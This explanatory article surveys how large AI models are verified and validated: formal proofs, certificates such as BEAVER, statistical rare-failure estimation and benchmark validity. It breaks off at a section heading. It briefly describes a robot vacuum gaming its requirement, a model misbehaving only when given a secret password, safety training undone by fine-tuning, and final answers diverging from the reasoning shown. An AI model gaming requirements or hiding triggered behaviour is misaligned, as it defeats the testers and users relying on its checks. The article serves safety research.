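# Verifying and validating large AI models, and the case for academic access to frontier systems

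## What verification and validation mean for a large AI model

Verification and validation are terms from systems and software engineering for two checks that engineers make before they rely on a system. Verification checks that the system meets a stated requirement. Validation checks that the requirement, or the test that stands in for it, captures what matters in real use. For about a decade, researchers have tried to apply both checks to artificial intelligence, most recently to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

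Large AI models are difficult to verify and validate partly because developers train them instead of writing their behaviour line by line. Limited access adds to the difficulty. A few companies build most frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given date) and mostly keep them on their own servers, so university researchers can check only what these companies let outsiders access.

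### Two questions and a wet runway

The usual short definitions of verification and validation go back to the software engineer Barry Boehm's *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984). The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes his question for validation, "am I building the right product?", and his question for verification, "am I building the product right?" The current edition of IEEE 1012, the engineering standard on the subject (IEEE, 2025), covers both whether the products of each development activity conform to that activity's requirements and whether the finished product satisfies its intended use and its users' needs. Passing one check does not guarantee passing the other. *The difference between verification and validation* (2010), a blog post that reprints guidance its author drafted for NASA in the 1990s, says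 that verification helps to determine whether software is of high quality but will not ensure that the system is useful.

Software can pass verification and fail validation, as happened when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain in Warsaw on 14 September 1993. The aircraft's software blocked the spoilers (wing panels that help to slow the plane) and the thrust reversers until it detected that the plane was on the ground, because using either in the air is dangerous. The spoilers required a load of at least 6.3 tons on each main landing gear leg, or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers required the load, whatever the wheel speed. The crew had been warned of wind shear, a sudden change of wind, so they came in fast and banked slightly to the right. The left gear touched down nine seconds after the right, and water on the runway kept the wheels from spinning up. *Extracts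 from the Warsaw Accident Report* puts the resulting delay in spoilers and thrust reversers at about nine seconds. The plane ran off the end of the runway, and two of the 70 people on board died.

The investigators put the crew's decisions first among the causes and the aircraft's design second. The software itself had no errors. *Safety requirements*, a section of the textbook *Software Engineering*, describes a program that operated according to its specification, and a specification that had left out a rare situation. Verification would have passed this software. To catch the fault, somebody had to ask whether a plane could be on the ground and still show neither sign of it, and that is a question for validation. (The distinction only holds if "requirement" means the written one. If it means the actual need, which was to stop the aircraft, then the software failed its requirement and the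 two checks collapse into one.)

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda that first appeared in AI Magazine in 2015, put the same thing in a general form. Any verification result is a conditional:

> If the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.

A verified system can still do harm because φ is false in the real world. That is roughly what happened at Warsaw. The designers had assumed that a landed plane presses on both legs or spins its wheels. A verified system can also do harm because ψ itself is wrong. Russell and colleagues borrow an example from a standard AI textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It satisfies this requirement by endlessly dumping the dirt on the floor and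 cleaning it up again. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. No proof can rule out this kind of mistake, because there is no formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against. Validation therefore needs evidence about the world and about what people want from the system.

In AI, this work is usually called TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses evaluation as the umbrella term. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and testing is one of many methods of evaluation. Verification requires only a specification, but under the outline, validation requires the evaluator to know the use case, the context and the needs of the organisation that will run the system.

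This vocabulary is not settled. In August 2026 NIST still listed the planned standard as a draft outline. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for designing assessments, was open for comment until 6 October. The first question on its list was how to define the four terms.

### The parts of a large model

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for computing with them. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, put the usual number of weights at more than 10 billion. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and processes them through many layers. The intermediate results are called activations. A researcher who can read them has some chance of working out how the model produced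 an output, which the output alone may not reveal. The last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

Because of sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers on two runs. Huang and colleagues single out this difference from earlier neural networks, such as image classifiers, for which researchers developed most verification and validation techniques. It also means that a test that finds no failures is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt once in a thousand runs, a tester who tries the prompt a hundred times will miss it about 90% of the time.

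Training sets the weights. The developer starts from random values, feeds in text and measures the model's error by how little probability it gave to the token that came next. The training program then computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the error would change if each weight moved slightly. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Gradients are also useful for testing. A researcher who can compute how a change in the *input* would alter the output can search systematically for prompts that cause bad answers, instead of guessing.

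Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people give feedback on the model's outputs, the developer fits a reward function to that feedback, and further training adjusts the weights so that the outputs earn more reward. The reward function is perhaps the nearest thing to a requirement in the whole process, but it is only a learned approximation of what people value. Fine-tuning can also undo the effects of earlier training, so a check of the original model does not carry over to the fine-tuned one. Gruetzemacher, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning a Thriving Ecosystem for Testing & Evaluating Advanced AI*, warned that a model could unlearn its safety restrictions when somebody fine-tunes it for a special purpose, possibly without the developer noticing.

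Users almost always interact with a deployed system rather than a bare model. The system includes the model, the developer's standing instructions, the tools the model can call, filters on inputs and outputs, and the routing that decides which model handles a request. Huang and colleagues describe such filters, or guardrails, as already common practice in 2023. A tester who sees a refusal from the deployed system may not be able to tell whether the model or a filter produced it. How much a tester can find out also depends on whether the model is closed or open-weight. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others reach the model only through an interface, while anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model.

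### What is different about checking such a model

An engineer who wanted to know why the Airbus did not brake could find the figure of 6.3 tons in the specification. A large model has no specification where its behaviour can be looked up this way. Its behaviour comes from its weights, and no line in them corresponds to "refuse to help with a burglary". Conventional software can be verified to a very high standard. Russell and colleagues cited seL4, a complete operating-system kernel that its makers checked mathematically against a formal specification. For learned systems they saw much weaker guarantees, of the form "with high probability the error is small", which held mostly under unrealistic assumptions and even then needed prohibitively large samples. Ten years later, NIST's outline describes formal verification of large models as not generally achievable and says evaluators should expect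 their results to show tendencies and likelihoods.

The range of inputs is also open-ended. The Airbus software read a few sensors, and its designers could in principle have listed every combination that mattered. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token prompts, and real prompts can be thousands of tokens long. Testers have to choose which part of this space to sample, and users will write prompts that fall outside that part.

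A large model can also have many uses. The same model may draft letters and answer medical questions, and an error rate that is tolerable in one use can be unacceptable in the other. If validation requires a known use, nobody can validate a general-purpose model once and for all, only a system built on it for a particular purpose. NIST adds that the necessary knowledge is split between different parties. The developer understands the model but is unlikely to know how resellers, service providers and end users will employ it, while the end user knows the context but lacks the developer's technical insight. A company that hosts its own model has a better view of use than NIST's wording suggests, because it sees every request, but its logs don't record what a doctor or a clerk then did with the answer.

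### The research agenda since 2015

Russell and colleagues wrote their priorities with input from a 2015 conference on the future of AI, and the text became the basis for an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. They divided the work of making AI robust into four problems:

- verification: "Did I build the system right?"
- validity: "Did I build the right system?"
- security, or how to prevent intentional manipulation by unauthorised parties
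- control: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

They hoped to verify AI systems largely through modular design. An agent would consist of separate parts, such as a predictive model, a utility function and a learning element, and engineers would combine guarantees about the parts into a guarantee about the whole. The field mostly did not adopt this design. A large language model is one trained network in which nobody can identify the utility function. NIST's outline now lists the difficulty of breaking AI systems into separately checkable units among the main obstacles to evaluation.

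The 2023 survey by Huang and colleagues, which has more than 370 references, groups techniques for verifying and validating language models into four families. Falsification and evaluation means looking for failures through attacks on the model, benchmarks, comparison with human experts and statistical testing. Verification means trying to prove that a property holds for a whole set of inputs. Runtime monitoring means watching the system in operation for unusual inputs, attacks and bad outputs. The fourth family, regulations and ethical use, differs from the others because it concerns rules for people. None of the four is named for validation or mainly concerned with it, which fits the survey's criticism that researchers had concentrated on identifying vulnerabilities, with limited effort on systematic ways to evaluate and verify models.

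Huang and colleagues also expected white-box techniques, which take the model's weights as input, to work poorly at this scale, and urged researchers to concentrate on black-box techniques, which need only outputs. If they are right, giving a university the weights of a frontier model would not produce a proof that the model is safe. But their reason is that methods that process every weight require too much computation. That reason does not obviously apply to uses of a model's internals that require less computation, such as reading activations or fine-tuning the model to see what changes, so these uses could still justify deep access.

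By 2026 much of the attention had moved to agents, models that plan and carry out several steps with tools. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on the formal verification of such plans. Its main finding is that specification is the bottleneck. When researchers translate a requirement from ordinary language into a formal one, the result is usually well-formed but often differs in meaning from the original, so a proof built on it gives false assurance. Russell and colleagues had already observed in 2015 that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code. Runtime monitoring is the most mature approach in the review and the only one with demonstrated use in production, but its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. Even blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably result in the agent completing its task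 safely, though that finding rests mainly on a single study.

### Who does the checking

Developers, university researchers, independent evaluators such as Apollo Research and the non-profit METR, and state bodies such as NIST and the UK's AI Security Institute all test AI models, but they do not all mean the same thing by a test. One group may report that it evaluated a model after running a question set, and another after spending weeks trying to break it. In 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues identified four schools of testing. The TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) school comes from measurement science and government laboratories, and aims to certify systems. The benchmark school ranks models by their scores on shared datasets. The "evals" school looks for dangerous capabilities by attacking and stress-testing a model. Gruetzemacher and colleagues place the leading developers,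 METR and Apollo in this school, and regard it as the closest to the developers and the furthest from traditional TEVV practice. The cognitive school draws on psychology to try to measure underlying abilities that would explain a model's performance across tasks.

The groups also differ in what they can access and what they may publish, although terms vary from case to case. A developer has access to everything, including the weights, training data and usage records, and decides which results to publish. An independent evaluator's agreement with the developer sets its access, which can include a model before its release, and can restrict what it publishes. State institutes work under voluntary agreements or legal powers, and have duties of confidentiality that a university does not. Academics are in most respects the freest to publish, but they usually have the least access to closed models,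 which they use through the same interface as any paying customer.

A state body can sometimes be useful without deep access to a model. *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, describes a July 2026 NIST programme in which researchers submit models for testing on data that NIST keeps hidden. Nobody can train a model on the answers, which removes one common reason to distrust a benchmark score. However, participation is voluntary, and the first three tasks cover only image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

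## Verification: checking a model against a stated requirement

Verification needs a specification, which is a requirement precise enough to show whether a system meets it, such as "the output stays between 0 and 1." "The model is honest" is not yet precise enough, because two careful readers could read the same transcript and disagree about whether the model was honest.

Definitions that are easy to check tend to differ somewhat from what people meant. Honesty, for example, could be specified as giving the same answer to a factual question however the user words it. A program can check that, but a model that repeated the same falsehood every time would pass. A definition closer to the ordinary meaning would compare the model's answer with what the model believes, but this requires defining a belief in terms of several billion numbers and finding a way to measure it.

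### Requirements that a program can check

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, use the word "oracle" for a program that reads a complete response and returns yes or no, always the same for the same response. They take three oracles from existing safety benchmarks to test their verifier:

- For privacy, a response fails if it contains one of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of a bankrupt company's mail.
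- For code security, a response fails if it matches a rule in a detector of insecure C and C++ code.
- For toxicity, a response fails if a classifier called Detoxify gives it, or any opening part of it, a score of at least 0.5.

Each of these oracles is much narrower than the property it stands for. A model can leak an address that isn't on the list, or write insecure code that no rule describes, and still pass. Wadhwa and colleagues accept this. They write that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that program security is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can correctly judge every program. Their guarantees therefore hold relative to the oracle, and they point out that benchmarks depend on the same oracles. That is a fair reply, though readers may more easily forget the oracle when the result is a proof than when it is a benchmark score.

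Specifications for language models usually also contain a probability, because the same prompt can produce different answers. A typical one, from *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), requires the probability of a safe response to be at least 0.99 on a distribution of prompts designed to elicit harm. Someone has to choose the distribution, define "safe" and set the threshold before anyone can check the requirement. Chaudhary and colleagues built Lumos, a programming language for writing such specifications, because earlier ones were written into one-off test scripts. A small change to the requirement meant rewriting the script, and a policymaker could not audit what was being required.

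### A proof by hand

Many neural networks consist largely of units that compute ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with one input and two such units:

> y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between 0 and 1

The requirement is that y ≥ −0.1. A tester could try a thousand values of x and find no violation, but a proof must also cover all the untested values in between.

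Interval arithmetic, the least computationally demanding method, tracks only the smallest and largest value that each quantity can take. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The quantity x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a lower bound of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and an upper bound of 1 − 0 = 1, so −0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1. This is correct but too loose to show whether the requirement holds, because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both units receive the same x. For y to reach −0.5, x would have to be 0 in the first unit and 1 in the second.

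Splitting the problem at x = 0.5 repairs this:

- When x is between 0 and 0.5, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x, which lies between 0 and 0.5.
- When x is between 0.5 and 1, both units pass their inputs through, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

In both cases y is at least 0, so the requirement holds for every x in the range.

The first unit needed no split because its input is never negative. Any unit whose input can have either sign may need one, and each split can double the number of cases, so n such units can give 2^n cases. With 300 such units, that is about 2 × 10^90.

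Verifiers deal with this in two ways. Complete methods keep splitting until they reach an answer, however long that takes, while incomplete methods run faster but give looser bounds. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, calls a bound "sound" if it never underestimates the worst case. The bound −0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1 is sound, but it also illustrates Ataei's opening complaint that when a sound bound is weak, the tester cannot tell whether the model is fragile or the method is loose.

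### From aircraft to attention

In the best-known early success, Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft (*Reluplex*, 2017). The system's designers had considered replacing a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU units. Each network took five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and scored five possible pieces of advice. One requirement was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

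Reluplex avoids most of the 2^300 cases by postponing the splits. It lets some units violate the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits into cases only when the repairs keep failing. Katz and colleagues proved several requirements this way and found a counterexample to another. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no algorithm that is fast on every network. The specification was easier to write than one for a chatbot would be, because all five inputs were physical quantities.

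In 2026 Ataei described certification as mature for networks made of such piecewise-linear units. Large language models add attention, which lets each token draw on the others. The model gives each token a query vector and a key vector, and multiplies one token's query by another token's key to get a score. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, which set how much the first token takes from each of the others. If the input can vary, both the query and the key can vary, so the verifier has to bound a product of two unknowns. This product can't be split into a finite set of linear pieces.

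Ataei proves that the difficulty comes from this product and not from softmax, which is usually blamed. When the query varies and each token can move anywhere within a box, finding the worst case for a single attention head (one of the parallel units that perform attention) is NP-hard even with two tokens. If the query is fixed, or if the tester lists the allowed substitutions for each token, an efficient algorithm finds the exact worst case. The second case suits text quite well, since a tester can list synonyms. Ataei also tested a new kind of bound on all the heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, and found it typically four to twenty times tighter than bounds from standard methods. But each certificate covers only one head, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads, with other layers between them.

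Certificates that run from a model's input to its output exist for much smaller attention models. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) studies image classifiers that split a picture of a handwritten digit into 16 patches. The requirement is that the classifier's answer stays the same when every pixel can change by up to a small amount. A naive search for the exact bounds on the softmax step over K tokens would examine 2^K combinations, but the paper proves that K + 1 are enough. For a classifier that only separates 0 from 1, at a perturbation size of 0.03, the method raised the share of correctly classified images with a certificate from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, the share rose from 0.1% to 1.2%.

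That drop, from one easy task to another only slightly harder, gives some idea of how far verification is from working on a frontier model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that the two main families of exact and approximate tools, SMT solvers such as Reluplex and abstract interpretation (of which interval arithmetic is a simple case), so far apply only to small networks. It also says that progress should make individual properties verifiable for models with billions of weights. Even then, the tester would need a requirement worth proving. Slightly brightening a pixel rarely changes what a picture shows, but replacing the single word "can" with "cannot" reverses an instruction. There is no mathematics yet for describing which changes of wording preserve meaning.

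### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A verifier that understood how a network works could perhaps skip most of the cases. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to gain that understanding by working out from a model's weights what algorithm it has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this approach on a task small enough to check every case. They trained 151 tiny transformers, with about 8,300 weights each, to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. The models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

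The simplest proof of that figure runs the model on all 64^4 inputs, about 17 million, and takes roughly 2^47 arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues studied the weights and found that the models give exponentially more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. This let them prove results about groups of inputs at once. Each proof combines a fixed mathematical argument with a calculation on the weights. The argument shows that, for any model of this design, the calculation never returns more than the true accuracy.

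| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Use the model's division into separate paths | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also use most of the explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Still shorter proofs give up more of the guarantee for the computation they save, and some of the shortest guaranteed practically nothing. This happens because an explanation never covers all of the weights. The unexplained part looks like noise, and a proof must assume that the noise does as much damage as possible. In a model with many layers these worst cases compound, even if the actual noise is small. Gross and colleagues call this the key obstacle, and it should get worse with size, because a frontier model has many more layers and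 far more weights that nobody can explain.

Compact proofs may be more useful for testing explanations than for certifying models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats them as tests of a researcher's claim about how a model computes something, where a short proof with a tight bound is evidence that the claim is accurate and simple, and a failed proof shows that the explanation left out something important.

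### The largest language models with certificates

Unlike the methods above, which are designed to cover many inputs at once, BEAVER covers one prompt at a time. This seems to be why it gives sound bounds for larger language models than other methods from 2025 and 2026. Wadhwa and colleagues applied it to five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion weights, the largest being Llama-3.3-70B.

BEAVER builds a tree of possible answers. Each branch is a token, and the model supplies its probability. At each step, the program extends the most probable unfinished answer by one token in every possible way. When an answer is complete, the oracle labels it as passing or failing. Suppose the passing answers so far have a total probability of 0.55 and the failing ones 0.15. The remaining 0.30 belongs to unfinished answers, so the probability of a passing response must be between 0.55 and 0.85. If the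 tester requires at least 0.9, the prompt has already failed and the program can stop.

Each task had 300 prompts, which combined ordinary requests with adversarial instructions. Wadhwa and colleagues counted a prompt as safe if at least 90% of the probability went to passing answers, risky if less than 90% did, and open if the bounds were too loose to tell. On code security, Llama-3.3-70B was risky on 155 prompts, safe on 25 and open on 120. On toxicity, it was risky on 279 and safe on one. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, did best on toxicity, with 54 risky and 142 safe prompts. On the privacy task, the team combined the certificates with statistics over prompts and found with 95% confidence that each of the five models was risky on at least 42% of the adversarial contexts. Verifying a prompt took about two minutes.

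The researchers also used BEAVER to check whether reasoning models' answers follow from their reasoning. In code tasks, two models often drafted code in their reasoning that satisfied the oracle, but the final answer was certified as risky for 22% of these drafts from one model and 49% from the other. Someone who judged safety by reading only the reasoning would have missed this. The test covered only ten prompts per task.

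These are real guarantees about large models, but their scope is narrow. The answers were at most 16 tokens long for privacy and 32 for the other tasks, while a frontier model may write thousands, and the computation required grows with length. The results hold only for one way of sampling and for the prompts in the study. A model also counts as "safe" here even if one response in ten fails, which would be a lenient standard for a product with millions of users. So far, BEAVER is better at proving that a model violates a requirement than at proving that it meets one.

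### What a clean test shows

Statistical verification asks for less. The tester runs the system many times, counts the failures and calculates how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

> (1 − p)^n

If a system fails at least once in a thousand uses on average, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent trials is at most about 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore put the failure rate below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. More generally, the 95% upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. When some trials fail, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the corresponding interval, and both Chaudhary and colleagues and Wadhwa and colleagues use it.

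At ten million queries a day, a failure rate of 0.1% allows 10,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to one a day, the tester would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

The calculation requires independent trials drawn from the same distribution as the use the tester wants to make a claim about. Three thousand rewordings of ten questions are not 3,000 independent trials. Validation checks whether the trials resemble real use. Someone also has to recognise each failure, which usually means trusting another model as judge.

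Statistical verification works on any system that answers prompts, including closed ones, and it can reveal serious failures. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary and colleagues certified with high confidence that Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, gives safe driving advice at most 10% of the time when a car turns right in the rain. They call black-box statistical certification the strongest guarantee attainable for real deployments, because methods that use the weights scale badly, lose precision and require weights that the owners of closed models withhold. The results on attention support the first two reasons. But the overall claim is a little too strong, because *Lumos* itself uses BEAVER to get guaranteed bounds for each prompt before applying statistics across prompts. This works only if the tester can see the model's probabilities.

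### Estimating failures too rare to see

Ordinary tests often use one answer per prompt, so they can miss harmful answers that a model gives only some of the time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models without trying to bypass their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely next token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request from the same model, 74.0% of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

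Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid drawing 10,000 answers every time. The tester alters the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, samples from the altered version, and corrects for the alteration. If a harmful answer is a hundred times as likely under the altered version as under the original, the tester counts it as one hundredth of a failure. The average over all samples is an unbiased estimate of the original failure rate. With this method, they could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can shift the rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is little help in predicting the rate for another.

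Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, present a way to estimate the probability of rare failures without changing the model. They note that ordinary sampling may need around a million samples to reliably estimate a probability of 1 in 100,000. Their method pauses a set of answers partway through and sorts them by how likely each seems to end in failure. It copies those that seem most likely to fail, drops some of the rest, and adjusts a weight on each so that the total probability stays the same. The estimate is unbiased however the tester sorts the answers, but good sorting makes it more precise. Liu and colleagues use the model's internal activations to sort them.

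Failures can also be rare because very few inputs trigger them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this case in transformers of one, two and four layers. They picked output tokens that the model produces on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, measured the true rates by running more than four billion inputs, and limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs. One group of methods uses gradients to search for inputs that trigger the token. The other fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates to the rare region. Both groups beat plain sampling, and the search methods did best.

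Wu and Hilton remain interested in the second group of methods, which extrapolate from a model's internal values, because searching can miss dangerous behavior. A search has to find at least one input that triggers the behavior. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a secret password, the search will probably fail and the estimate will be zero. Extrapolation might, in principle, work without the password.

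Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, took this further on similarly small models. Their method breaks one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For example, nine steps that each succeed one time in ten give an overall probability of one in a billion. The method usually had less bias than the best earlier one, which tended to overestimate. Which method is preferable depends on the consequences of each kind of error. An auditor worried about catastrophe may prefer the earlier method because it errs on the high side, but a developer who has to investigate every alarm may not.

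*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from small tests to large deployments. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, measure how likely each test query is to produce a bad output, even if that output never appears. The highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way with the number of queries, so a curve fitted to the ten worst test queries can forecast the risk for a much larger number. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. These tests used closed models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which most outside researchers could not have studied in the same way. The forecasts also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, but an inventive attacker has good reason to send queries unlike those in the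 test.

All of these estimates also depend on how failure is defined, and the definition gets harder to trust as the failure rate falls. If an automatic judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, its results cannot support a claim that the true failure rate is one in a million, whatever the sampling method. The studies on tiny transformers avoid this problem by counting a single token, which is exact but does not closely match what a user would call harm.

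### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Some researchers think that testing will never be enough for very capable systems and that developers should aim for proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), set out a general design with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
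- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

Russell and Tegmark are among the co-authors, and the design extends the conditional from their 2015 agenda. The world model supplies the assumptions φ, and the safety specification supplies the requirement ψ. The certificate can bound the probability of a violation instead of ruling one out entirely.

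For a system that controls an insulin pump, the world model would be a set of equations for blood sugar, with ranges to cover differences between patients. The specification would say that blood sugar never falls to a dangerously low level. The verifier would prove that no sequence of doses the controller can choose could violate the specification for any patient within those ranges.

Critics doubt that such a world model can exist for the dangers people worry about most. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs concern symbols, and that guarantees about the physical world will at best cover rough approximations over short periods. Nobody has equations for what happens when a system gives a stranger advice on biology. Supporters reply that an incomplete world model can still be useful. It can use ranges where exact values are unknown,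 and a monitor can hand control to a simpler backup system when observations stop fitting the model. This works for the pump, but a general assistant would need ranges so wide that the proof would probably produce a true bound that rules out nothing, as in the interval calculation above.

A similar dispute concerns the specification. "Cause no harm" has no formal definition, and the review *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that translating ordinary language into formal requirements often changes the meaning. The usual response is to specify narrower requirements, such as a maximum dose, and have people review them. Verification can then guarantee only that the dose stays within the limit, so everything else is left to other safeguards.

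The third objection is that nobody can verify a frontier model's weights. Supporters reply, more convincingly this time, that nobody needs to. A large untrusted model can write a program or a control plan together with a proof that it meets the specification, and a small trusted program can check the proof and reject the output if the proof is faulty. Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it is very hard. The NP-hardness of certifying attention then doesn't matter, because the proof is about the output and nobody needs to understand the model that wrote it. The approach covers only outputs that have a formal meaning, such as software, chip designs and controllers. It offers little for a conversation with a distressed user, where the output is advice and the harm depends on what the person does next.

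### Which methods need the weights

The methods in this section require very different levels of access, and those that require the least give the weakest guarantees.

| Method | What the tester needs | Models in the study | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds on attention (Ataei; Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi) | Weights | Single heads of GPT-2 small; small image classifiers | Every input in a defined range |
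| Compact proofs (Gross and colleagues) | Weights and an explanation of them | One-layer transformers | Accuracy over all inputs |
| BEAVER (Wadhwa and colleagues) | Probabilities of the next token | Open-weight models up to 70 billion weights | Short answers to one prompt |
| Importance sampling of answers (Angell and colleagues) | Ability to alter the model and compare probabilities | Open-weight models such as Llama-3.1-8B | Estimated failure rate for one prompt |
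| Rare triggering inputs (Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu) | Gradients or activations | Transformers with one to four layers | Estimated rate of one output token |
| Forecasts from the worst queries (Jones and colleagues) | Output probabilities, or many samples per query | Claude models | Estimated risk at larger scale |
| Independent trials (Chaudhary and colleagues) | Outputs only | Any system that answers prompts | The distribution that the tester sampled |

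A university researcher with an ordinary customer account for a closed model is mostly limited to the last row. Repeated sampling can stand in for some of the missing probabilities, at a price. The developer could run any of these methods on its own model and publish the result, but outsiders would have to take its word for it, whereas anyone can recompute a certificate for an open-weight model. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, define verification partly by this ability of third parties to check a developer's claims, and list the verification of model properties among the unsolved problems. (Proving that the certified weights are the ones that answer users' requests is a further problem.)

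Proofs that start from the weights have covered only single attention heads and toy transformers, much as Huang and colleagues expected in 2023. Some methods that already work on large models don't need the weights. BEAVER uses only next-token probabilities, and in these experiments it kept at most the 500 most likely tokens at each step. In principle, a developer could provide those probabilities through an interface, and outsiders could then compute sound bounds for a closed model without receiving a copy of it.

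## Validation: whether a test measures what matters

Every guarantee in the previous section depends on something a person chose, such as a list of email addresses, a threshold or a distribution of prompts. Validation means examining those choices. With language models, researchers mostly validate benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

### Construct validity

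Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people claim it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and a language model's "reasoning" and "safety" are also hard to measure for this reason. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. A model could fail a problem because it misread the question or garbled the format, and the failure would still count as poor reasoning.

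Construct validity has several parts:

- Content validity is coverage of the subject. A maths exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so high marks on it do not show that a model can handle larger numbers.
- Predictive validity is agreement with later outcomes. Scores on a coding test should predict how well the model does on actual software projects.
- Ecological validity is resemblance between the test and the conditions of use. Without it, results may not transfer to a new setting.
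- Convergent and discriminant validity concern other tests. Scores should rise and fall with scores on tests of the same quality, and not with scores on tests of something else.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it claims to measure. Most papers (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" usually are. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took every item from data that was easy to get. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often can't tell whether one model's lead over another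 is due to chance.

These figures involve a fair amount of judgement. Two reviewers read the same 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which are often the ones in the news. Researchers can also fail to justify a good benchmark or argue persuasively for a bad one, so someone has to examine a benchmark's items and how models responded to them to find out whether it is valid.

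### Faulty items

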